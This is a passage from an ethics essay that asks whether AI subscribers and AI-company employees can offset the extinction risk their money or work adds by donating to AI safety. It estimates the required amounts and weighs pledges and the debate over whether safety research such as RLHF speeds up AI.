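Compensation for a risk of extinction would have to come in advance. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, the engineer would owe each person $10 a year for a one-in-a-million annual risk, or $80 billion a year in total.

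Even a company that could afford this would not get everyone's agreement, because some people would want more than $10 and some would refuse any amount. Poor people might accept less because they need the money more, which would make them the cheapest people to endanger. The future benefits of AI are even less certain to compensate people for the risk. A patient who dies a month before the cure arrives has borne the risk for nothing, and so has everyone else if the catastrophe happens.

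A safety donation has one clear advantage over paying people because it reduces the danger itself for everybody, including those who would have refused the $10.

### Who chooses the remedy

Suppose the taxi driver jumps the bridge without asking the passengers, but paid for new tyres before setting out. The tyres lower the chance of a fatal crash on the rest of a dangerous route by one percentage point, so the passengers are about as likely to get home as they would have been on the old tyres with no jump. They would still have preferred the new tyres and a five-minute wait, and the driver could easily have asked them.

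Acting without consent is more excusable for the engineer, who cannot ask eight billion people. An exact offset also requires less guesswork about what people want than Bostrom's argument does. The surgery in his argument is a good bet only for people who value extra years highly enough, whereas an exact offset leaves everyone's chance of dying in the catastrophe unchanged, whatever their age or attitude to risk. Someone who cared only about that chance would have no reason to prefer that the engineer had neither added the risk nor offset it.

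But in practice the engineer would also have to decide how much risk the work adds, how much the donation removes and what kind of safety work to fund. Other people could reasonably disagree with these decisions. Someone who wants AI to slow down may think that research on controlling new systems helps companies release them sooner. If the engineer funded that research, this person would think the engineer had made two bad decisions for them, first to add the risk and then to offset it this way.

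The engineer could let others guide how much to give and where. An independent body could estimate the risk, and the engineer could give more than the estimate calls for, in case it is too low. The money could go to something that people at risk have said they want, such as stronger public oversight, even if the engineer would rather fund research. This would remove much of the suspicion that the engineer had chosen the remedy and the amount for convenience. Those people could still welcome the donation without consenting to the work, just as a person can welcome the new tyres and still refuse the jump.

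## A subscriber who donates a dollar for every dollar paid to an AI company

Far more people pay AI companies than work for them, and their subscriptions accelerate capabilities by adding to the companies' revenue. *How Much Does It Cost to Offset an LLM Subscription* (Dickens, 2025) tries to work out how much a subscriber would have to donate to cancel the harm. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system behind a chatbot.) The post, published on 4 October 2025 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who want to do as much good as they can, estimates that a subscriber would have to donate $0.87 to AI safety charities for each dollar spent on a subscription, or about $17 a month for a $20 subscription.

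### From a subscription to a donation

Dickens thinks subscriptions do harm because companies spend some of the money on more powerful systems, which brings forward a superintelligent AI that might kill everyone. The estimate has four inputs:

1. Each extra dollar of revenue raises a company's value by about $7, as for a typical startup. Investors in 2025 valued Anthropic at 36 times its revenue, but Dickens puts the difference down to hopes for future products.
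2. A company raises and spends new capital equal to between 5 and 20 per cent of its value.
3. AI companies will spend $66 billion in 2026.
4. Cancelling all the harm from that spending would cost 10 to 100 times the budget of the AI safety field, which is $30 million to $100 million a year.

If *r* is the rise in value per dollar of revenue, *f* the fraction of that value the company spends, *S* the industry's total spending and *C* the cost of cancelling all the harm, the donation owed per dollar is

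*d* = *r* × *f* × *C* / *S*.

With *r* at 7, *f* at 10 per cent, and *C* at $1.8 billion (30 times $60 million), a dollar of subscription leads to 70 cents of extra spending, and every $37 of spending needs $1 of donations. The subscriber therefore owes about 2 cents.

That is far below $0.87 and also below the median of $0.06 that Dickens reports. The main reason is that Dickens used ranges instead of single values, in a programming language called Squiggle, where a range normally includes possible values beyond both ends. Multiplying several such ranges gives a lopsided result, because the cost cannot fall below zero but can rise very high. If an input is equally likely to be a tenth of its middle value or ten times as much, its average is about five times the middle value. Even with every range at its upper end, a value of 7 for *r* gives only $0.21, so the mean of $0.87 depends heavily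 on extreme possibilities.

The formula does not include the chance of catastrophe, because Dickens treats harm as proportional to spending. Suppose a year of the industry's spending raises the chance of extinction by one percentage point, or 80 million expected deaths. A $240 annual subscription, which leads to $168 of extra spending, would then cause about a fifth of an expected death, the same as 200 return flights from London to Bangkok on John and colleagues' estimate. If the industry's spending raises the chance by only a thousandth of a percentage point, the subscription does less harm than one of those flights.

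The model leaves out two opposing effects. A company can spend the subscription itself as well as the capital it helps attract, which could raise the extra spending from 70 cents to as much as $1.70. But investors who put more into one AI company may put less into another, so total industry spending may rise by less than that company's does.

Dickens decided to donate an extra $240 a year, a dollar for every dollar spent on Anthropic's chatbot Claude, because the estimate was too imprecise to justify a figure like 87 cents. Dickens has "no clue" what cancelling all the harm would cost, and notes that a particular donation may do more or less good than the average one. Paying Anthropic might be good if it is the least dangerous AI company, though Dickens doubts it. Dickens is also undecided whether offsetting makes moral sense.

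### What the figures for 2026 change

Dickens based the $66 billion on what three companies raised in 2025: $40 billion for OpenAI, $13 billion for Anthropic and perhaps $10 billion for xAI. If this was half the industry's funding and had to last 18 months, as the post assumes, annual spending should come to $84 billion.

The companies have since grown much larger. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company lost $10.9 billion in that quarter and $10.1 billion in the one before, when revenue was about a third lower. Its costs were therefore about $21 billion and $17 billion, a rate of about $75 billion a year. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3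 billion and an adjusted operating profit of $1.62 billion in the first half of the year, which implies costs of about $29 billion a year. Together, the two companies spend roughly $105 billion a year.

A broader measure would include the data centres that AI runs on. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald 2026) puts the planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026) gives a figure of up to $828 billion for five large technology companies. Some of this spending is not for AI. It would also be wrong to add it to the $105 billion, because AI developers rent computing capacity from some of these companies.

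Safety funding has grown too. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders whose expected donations for 2026 add up to about $1.85 billion, compared with $0.57 billion in 2025. The list counts some money twice, and more than half of the 2026 total is $1 billion from the foundation Coefficient Giving for all catastrophic risks, not just AI. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, uses a stricter definition of AI safety and estimates 2025 funding at $0.22 billion, which is still more than twice the top of Dickens's range.

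The table shows how these figures change the donation owed per dollar. The last two columns are scaled from Dickens's reported results, assuming the uncertainty stays proportionally as wide.

| Industry spending | Safety budget | Using single values | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $66 billion | $60 million | $0.02 | $0.06 | $0.87 |
| $105 billion | $60 million | $0.01 | $0.04 | $0.55 |
| $105 billion | $220 million | $0.04 | $0.14 | $2.00 |
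| $105 billion | $1.85 billion | $0.37 | $1.16 | $17 |
| $828 billion | $1.85 billion | $0.05 | $0.15 | $2.10 |

In the fourth row, someone with a $20 subscription would have to donate about $340 a month. Dickens defines the cost of cancelling all the harm as a multiple of the current safety budget, so a subscriber owes more whenever philanthropists give more to AI safety. This is odd, because extra funding does not make AI harder to make safe.

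It seems more plausible that the total cost of offsetting grows with the industry than that it stays at the original $300 million to $10 billion. This year's safety funding already falls within that range, so if the cost were fixed, the field might already have cancelled all the harm, which is hard to believe. If the cost grows in proportion to the industry, each $37 of AI spending still requires $1 of donations and the original estimate still holds, although that ratio was always a guess. Charging each subscriber a share of the total cost at least resembles Berkey's rule that people should pay what offsetting would cost if everyone did it.

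The first input is just as uncertain. Tully reports that Anthropic expected a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion when it went public, about 41 times its annualized second-quarter revenue. Using 41 instead of 7 would make every figure in the table about six times larger. But investors are paying mostly for future growth, and one more dollar of revenue may barely change their expectations. The second input is better supported. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May and expected another $100 billion from going public, together about 9 per cent of its valuation.

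### The average case and the typical case

The gap between a mean of $0.87 and a median of $0.06 matters morally. If the uncertainty is entirely about how much harm the subscription does, and the true cost follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a scale where each step multiplies the cost by the same amount), these two figures determine how likely any given donation is to be large enough.

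| Donation per dollar | Monthly donation for a $20 subscription | Chance that it cancels the added risk |
|---|---|---|
| $0.06 | $1.20 | 50% |
| $0.87 | $17 | 88% |
| $1.00 | $20 | 89% |
| $2.70 | $54 | 95% |
| $13 | $260 | 99% |

A subscriber who gives $0.87 cancels the expected harm and will probably have given far more than was needed. But the donation has a 12 per cent chance of being too small, and in those cases a full offset would cost about $6 on average. These cases account for 88 per cent of the expected harm.

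Whether this is a problem depends on what a constraint against net harm requires. It might require people to cancel the harm they can expect to do, to be fairly sure of cancelling all of it, or to actually cancel it all.

The argument for judging by expected harm is that uncertainty about a risk is part of the risk. In the earlier comparison of AI to a lottery, some tickets are marked "catastrophe". If a subscription is equally likely to mark two more tickets or none, and a donation is certain to erase one mark, then as far as anyone can tell, the two together leave nobody's chances worse. This fits Barry and Cullity's view that we should judge risks by the evidence available beforehand.

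If a million subscribers rely on the same wrong estimate of what it costs to make AI safe, they will all give too much or all give too little, so their mistakes won't cancel out. This is less reassuring than offsetting flights, where a million people funding a thousand separate projects can expect some projects to do better than promised and others worse.

Someone who thinks harming counts for more than helping could also object that giving too much in most cases does not make up for giving too little in a few. With a donation of $0.87 per dollar paid, the expected excess and the expected shortfall are both about 65 cents. If a shortfall counts ten times as much as an excess of the same size, the donation has to rise to nearly $5 per dollar.

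Requiring a high probability of success avoids relying on averages, but any cut-off is arbitrary. A donation of $2.70 is enough in 95 per cent of cases, but the other 5 per cent contain three quarters of the expected harm. The standard is also far too lenient if it means a high probability of harming nobody. One subscription will almost certainly make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens, so a subscriber who donates nothing could meet that standard, as could Smith's roulette player with 100,000 revolvers.

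Deigan's rule seems to depend on the actual result, since it forbids people to make a positive total contribution to a harm. By that standard, a subscriber whose donation doesn't fully offset the harm has done wrong, even if nobody could have known it wouldn't. This may be a good account of what would have been best, but it gives subscribers no way to tell how much to give. Expected harm seems a better standard for deciding that, provided subscribers give more if new evidence shows that the harm is greater than they thought.

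Cancelling the subscription avoids the problem because it adds no risk, whatever the true figures are. Cancelling is also usually a much smaller sacrifice than leaving a job. People who depend on a chatbot for work may have a good reason to keep paying, but those who use it mainly for entertainment would find it harder to justify relying on such an uncertain offset.

### Whether money can make AI safe

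Dickens assumes that enough money would make AI safe, but admits that this is clearly false. Dickens suspects that even spending 100 times as much on pure alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would not be enough, but thinks that it probably would be if some of the money went to policy and advocacy, or to projects that persuade AI companies to spend more on safety.

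Useful projects need people as well as money. In Chuzeville's main scenario, annual funding for AI safety jumps from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, as money from OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic's founders becomes available. The field can use only $0.92 billion of this well in 2028, and does not catch up until 2033. By then, about $20 billion has had to wait or go elsewhere. Chuzeville presents this as a scenario, not a forecast, but if something like it happens, a donation made in 2028 might sit unused for years while the AI company spends the subscription immediately. Subscribers would then need to find a project that was still short of money, and avoid safety research that itself speeds up AI.

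If there is even a 1 per cent chance that no amount of money would be enough, the average cost of a full offset is infinite, although the median hardly changes. Subscribers may still be able to cancel the expected harm. Suppose a subscription is certain to add one unit of risk, and a donated dollar is equally likely to remove ten units or a tenth of a unit. A full offset costs either 10 cents or $10, which averages $5.05. But a dollar removes about five units on average, so a donation of 20 cents is enough to cancel the expected harm.

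The figure of $0.87 combines uncertainty about the harm and about what donations achieve, so it may be more than a subscriber needs to give to leave everyone's chances unchanged. But if money could do little to make AI safe, the donation would protect hardly anyone from the risk the subscription had added.

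## Employees of AI companies who donate to safety

Employees of an AI company do some of its work themselves, whereas a subscriber pays for a tiny share of it. In 2026 Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, proposed on the discussion forum LessWrong that safety staff at AI companies sign a pledge not to work on capabilities. Before starting any project, even one described as safety work, signatories would also ask whether it did more good than harm, and they would resist choosing projects to get promoted. Gao later added a promise to keep in touch with safety researchers outside the leading companies who could criticise their plans, and claimed to have followed roughly these rules for five years at OpenAI.

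Another user, who seems to work in safety funding, suggested a different pledge, in which employees would estimate how much their work speeds up AI and give part of their pay to safety to make up for it. The user asked what share would be right and why people seemed to dislike the idea.

### What share of a salary

One commenter guessed that the right share of salary to donate was around 100 per cent on average, though it would vary greatly. The commenter thought a unit of safety does about 20 times as much good as a unit of capabilities does harm, so 5 per cent would be enough if donors could buy safety work as easily as companies buy capabilities work. But the commenter also thought safety was hard to buy, and the 100 per cent figure implies that a donated dollar buys only about a twentieth as much safety work as a company's dollar buys capabilities work.

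The proposer preferred a pledge of 10 per cent. By the proposer's rough estimate, the industry spends 1,000 times as much on capabilities as on safety, and the ratio would eventually fall to ten to one if every employee took the pledge. The estimate of 1,000 to one is plausible. A commenter on *Mikhail Samin's Shortform* put capabilities spending at $200 billion and safety spending at $0.1 billion, a ratio of 2,000 to one. OpenAI and Anthropic together spend $105 billion a year, about 480 times Chuzeville's strict estimate of safety funding in 2025.

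But ten to one is too optimistic, because AI companies also spend heavily on computing. If pay is a fifth of their costs, a tenth of everyone's pay is a fiftieth of the total, and the ratio falls only to about 50 to one. A ratio of budgets also doesn't show how much any employee owes, which depends on how much risk the employee's work adds and how much a donation removes. An extra dollar may well remove more risk when the safety field is small.

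The two guesses have very different consequences for an engineer who earns $400,000 a year and whose work adds a one-in-a-million risk each year. If cancelling that risk takes the whole salary, a one-in-a-million reduction costs $400,000, not the $20,000 assumed so far. The engineer could just about pay this by living on savings. If doing harm also counts ten times as much as allowing it, the offset costs $4 million a year, which no ordinary employee could pay from what they earn at the job.

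### Objections to the pledge

One critic, apparently the former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo, replied that economic reasoning was the problem because people use it to escape moral obligations, and asked what would happen if the law let people offset murder. Ngo was then publishing a retrospective on AI alignment that includes *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026). The proposer answered that very few people think capabilities work is as bad as murder, and compared the pledge to carbon offsets and to taxes and licences for pollution, noise and gambling.

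Pointing out that capabilities work is less serious than murder may not be enough, because John and colleagues argue that no clear line separates small wrongs from grave ones. The comparison with taxes has a different weakness. A public authority sets a pollution tax and can raise it if the damage turns out to be worse than expected, whereas under the proposed pledge the people who cause the risk would decide how much they owe.

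Another commenter objected that nothing can offset creating something that ends the world. That is true once the world has ended, but the engineer only raises the chance of that happening, and a donation can lower the same chance. The commenter's better point was that truly offsetting some harms costs far more than people who buy offsets are used to paying. In a further reply, someone, probably Gao, doubted that there was any clean way to offset harm, since some harms are very hard to express in dollars and some ways of doing good are no substitute for avoiding certain harms.

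Others asked what the pledge was for. Colleagues learn something about a person who promises not to work on capabilities, and the promise makes it easier for that person to refuse such work when a manager asks for it. Promising to give money to "safety causes" has neither effect, and the money might even fund work that speeds up AI. The proposer also knew that people sometimes feel freer to do something bad after doing something good.

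### Betting twice on the same idea

The most original objection concerned employees who already work on safety. They have bet their careers on the idea that their work makes AI less dangerous. If they are wrong, they may have done harm, and donating to similar work would add to that harm. The commenter who raised this did not reject offsetting altogether, but thought people should choose causes that protect against the particular harm they might be doing.

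Suppose a safety researcher thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that safety research at AI companies lowers the risk of catastrophe, and a 40 per cent chance that it raises the risk by speeding up AI. The researcher's job changes the risk by one in a million either way. A donation to similar research has the same effect. A donation to a campaign for slower development lowers the risk by one in a million if safety research raises it, and otherwise makes no difference. The table shows the change in risk, in millionths.

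| What the researcher does | If the research helps (60%) | If it backfires (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job only | −1 | +1 | −0.2 |
| Job and a donation to similar research | −2 | +2 | −0.4 |
| Job and a donation to the campaign | −1 | 0 | −0.6 |

The donation to research is respectable by the standard of expected harm, because it lowers the average risk. It would lower that risk more than the campaign does if each dollar of research did more than twice as much as the table assumes. By the same standard, this researcher has nothing to offset, because the job already lowers the average risk. But a researcher who gives as insurance against having done harm needs the donation to help in the second column, where the donation to research makes matters worse. Deigan's rule, which seems to depend on a person's actual contribution, would also favour the campaign.

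The objection is weaker against an engineer who builds capabilities, because the engineer's job is not already a bet on safety research. Still, both kinds of employee rely on the premise that donating to safety lowers risk.

### Whether safety research speeds up AI

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the best-known example of safety research that may have backfired. People compare a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it for language models partly as a step towards supervising AI systems more capable than humans. It also turned models that continued a text into assistants that followed instructions.

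Ngo argues that researchers who thought of themselves as working on alignment did much to speed up AI at all three leading companies. At OpenAI, ChatGPT drew on two of these researchers' projects: InstructGPT, which used RLHF, and WebGPT, which let a model look things up online. Some of WebGPT's developers justified it as a way to make models more honest. ChatGPT's launch brought many billions of dollars into the field. At Google DeepMind, a similar project called Sparrow contributed to the company's Gemini models. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had expected RLHF to fail, but said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." At Anthropic, researchers had to build an AI assistant before they could try to make it helpful, honest and harmless.

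Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI, has defended the work. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. Ngo replies that OpenAI's testers preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a model more than 100 times larger that was trained only on examples. OpenAI's statement describes the larger model only as GPT-3, and Ngo adds the detail about its training from a chart in the research paper. He also mentions an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had no RLHF and often behaved wildly.

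This evidence makes it likely that RLHF improved the product, but it does not show how long companies would have taken to find a substitute. A common excuse is that someone else would soon have done the same. Ngo points out that the people most likely to do so were other researchers who said they were motivated by safety. If each of them relied on the others to go ahead, the excuse may have been true for each researcher but still a poor defence of the group.

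Christiano's other argument is that holding back RLHF would have made progress slower at first and then faster and more abrupt. People would have underestimated AI for longer, then invested heavily once they noticed their mistake. This argument relies on an *overhang*, a store of easy improvements that somebody will eventually use all at once. It works only if something else, such as the supply of computer chips, stops early progress from leading to more progress. Ngo thinks recent events count against this. AI investment accounted for 39 per cent of growth in the US economy in the first nine months of 2025, so early success seems to have attracted the money to build more hardware. Some people who once used the overhang argument also now take seriously the possibility that AI could improve its own software very quickly without more chips, in which case an early start would be even more dangerous.

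The dispute has since moved to automated alignment research, in which AI systems do the research meant to make their successors safe. Ngo says Anthropic has pushed hard for this over the past year, and he expects it to speed up AI because the skills are so close to those needed to build more capable systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), instead lists a large, well-timed shift to automated alignment research among the good things an AI company could do. He also thinks that parts of the safety community have worried too much about accidentally speeding up AI, although he sees arguments on both sides.

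Another defence is that research on real systems almost always has some commercial use, so people who refuse to contribute anything to capabilities will contribute little to safety either. One LessWrong user would rather have ten units of safety progress and one of capabilities than one unit of safety progress and none of capabilities, where each unit takes a similar amount of work to discover. This preference is correct if a unit of capabilities does less than nine times as much harm as a unit of safety does good. RLHF may have been a much worse trade-off than that. Despite these criticisms, Ngo admires Anthropic's early work on what happens inside neural networks, and does not claim to know that faster AI has been bad for the world.

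Donors therefore cannot assume that anything called safety research reduces risk. Suppose a $20,000 donation lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a million if the research is good and raises it by the same amount if the research backfires. If the engineer is 90 per cent sure the research is good, the average reduction is 0.8 in a million, and fully offsetting a one-in-a-million risk costs $25,000. At 75 per cent it costs $40,000, and at 60 per cent, $100,000. If the research is as likely to backfire as to help, no donation is large enough.

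Even research that makes a system safer can lead a company to take more risks with it. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. If a company cancels half of each safety improvement by releasing more powerful systems, the engineer must give twice as much. If it cancels the whole improvement, giving more does not help. Gao, while working at OpenAI, judged that some safety research at AI companies does more good than harm but that the average project probably does not.

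### Giving money away to protect one's judgement

Bailey, an AI safety researcher, pledged to donate for a different reason. He was considering a job on the safety team at Google DeepMind and worried that the high pay might influence him, so he promised himself and several people close to him that, if he joined such a team, he would donate everything he earned beyond what a less lucrative job would have paid. He lives well below his means and had not thought he needed this precaution. But almost as soon as he made the promise, he became much less interested in the DeepMind job, although he had no offer yet and did not know the salary.

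One person's report about his own feelings is limited evidence, and the thought of giving away a large sum may feel worse than never having earned it. But the report is a useful warning for anyone estimating how much harm their own job does, because Bailey noticed the money's influence on him only by comparing how he felt with and without it. He thinks everyone who considers joining a leading AI company to reduce extinction risk should make the same promise.

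A participant in the pledge exchange thought that even this would leave a bad incentive in place, because people who give their surplus to a cause they believe in still have a reason to keep earning it and to do what the company asks. For example, someone replied to Bailey that if some valuable projects lacked only money, the chance to fund them might be a strong reason to take the DeepMind job after all. The participant suggested that employees instead give nearly everything they earn above about $100,000 to a randomly chosen, ineffective charity.

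Here is what each proposal would require of someone who could earn $400,000 at an AI company or $150,000 elsewhere, ignoring tax.

| Proposal | Amount given up each year | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent pledge | $40,000 | To offset harm |
| Bailey's commitment | $250,000 | To remove the attraction of higher pay |
| Burning pay above $100,000 | $300,000 | To remove the attraction of having more to give as well |
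| Guess of 100 per cent | $400,000 | To offset harm |

Bailey wants to make a better decision about whether to take the job, and neither he nor the person who burns money claims to cancel any harm. If Bailey decides that the job would raise the risk, the commitment gives him no reason to take it anyway. Someone who already works on capabilities could also make the same commitment, and might then find it easier to leave.

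If $20,000 buys a one-in-a-million reduction in risk, donating $300,000 could prevent 120,000 expected deaths, and burning the money would forgo that benefit. It would take a very serious distortion of judgement to make burning it the better choice. If safety donations achieve little, burning the money loses little, but the offset pledge wouldn't work either.

Employees who donate their salary still have a conflict of interest if they own shares in the company. Some of Anthropic's staff, like its founders, have pledged part of their equity to charity. One employee has described a matching scheme for early employees, in which the company adds three dollars for every dollar they give, on up to half of their shares. Under that scheme, an employee with $2 million in shares could give $1 million and charities would receive $4 million. But the gift is worth less if the company's value falls, so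 an employee who thinks the company should stop developing new models has to argue against the charities' financial interests as well as their own.

### Safety work inside a company

Carlsmith announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, for a job at Anthropic, where he would help write the document describing how its model Claude should think and behave. He believed he was well suited to this work, expected to learn a lot about how companies develop AI, and thought Anthropic might be where he could do the most to make the arrival of advanced AI go well.

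He was joining an industry he thought was dangerous. He put the probability that the technology would destroy humanity's future in double digits, and said that Anthropic had a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it. He thought that no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and that benefits such as better medicine did not currently justify building superintelligence. In his view, the only good justification was that somebody else might build it anyway, and the proper solution to that was for everyone to hold back together.

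Carlsmith nevertheless judged that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because a company at the frontier can set an example for the industry, publish research on dangerous behaviour and support regulation. The industry seemed worse to him when he imagined it without Anthropic, but he admitted that this comparison could mislead, since it depends partly on what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He was also wary of counting on the company to do the right thing when that would be very expensive.

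He also argued that the question about Anthropic as a whole need not settle whether he should work there. In a footnote, he says the main consequentialist reason against joining a harmful institution is that a new employee will probably strengthen whatever it already does, though a particular person's work can be an exception. Even then, he adds, there remain the questions of whether a constraint forbids taking part and whether one should choose as if deciding for everyone who reasons similarly. He does not try to answer these in full, and relies on a fairly strong intuition that some people he knows at AI companies are right to be there.

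The engineer could donate without building capabilities, but helping to write Claude's instructions from inside Anthropic requires joining the company. If this safety work also speeds up AI, the good and the harm come from the same job. That makes the case more like that of a doctor who must amputate a leg to save the patient, and Carlsmith does not need an offset if the benefit is large enough and he could not achieve it in a less harmful way.

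Those conditions are demanding, and whether someone meets them depends on the job. Carlsmith can say that only Anthropic decides how Claude should behave, but a safety researcher who could do the same experiments at a university has a much weaker excuse. Bailey applied this test to himself and thought his work at DeepMind might advance capabilities more than safety, serve mainly to protect the company's reputation, or lead him to believe wrongly that alignment was easy. He otherwise expected to join Australia's new AI safety institute, so the DeepMind job had to be better than that, not just better than doing nothing.

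The same disagreement came up in response to Gao's pledge. One commenter argued that when a worried employee resigns, the company hires somebody slightly less competent and much less concerned about risk. The commenter guessed that if only some of the worried employees left and most of their unworried colleagues stayed, progress would slow by 1 per cent and awareness of the danger within the field would fall by 10 per cent. Another replied that people who leave can also oppose the company from outside, and that Daniel Kokotajlo had done more good by quitting OpenAI than he could have by staying. Either may be right about particular people. But the argument for staying depends on employees using their influence to make the company more careful, so it hardly applies to an engineer whose only contribution to safety is a donation they could make from anywhere.

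Ngo distrusts all such reasoning about one person's effect because people can easily imagine an alternative that makes their own choice look good. Ngo suggests that people choose as if they were deciding for many others, who may copy them or reason as they do, and expects that fewer would then join unethical organisations with the aim of limiting the harm. Engineers who followed this advice would ask whether they want everyone in their position to work and donate, or everyone to stop.

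*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a way to make the second option practical. Employees would promise to stop advancing AI for a set number of months, but only if enough people at every leading company signed the same promise. During that time they could take leave or work on safety. An engineer who stays only because a rival would carry on could still sign, because they would not have to stop unless enough of the rivals' staff had signed too.
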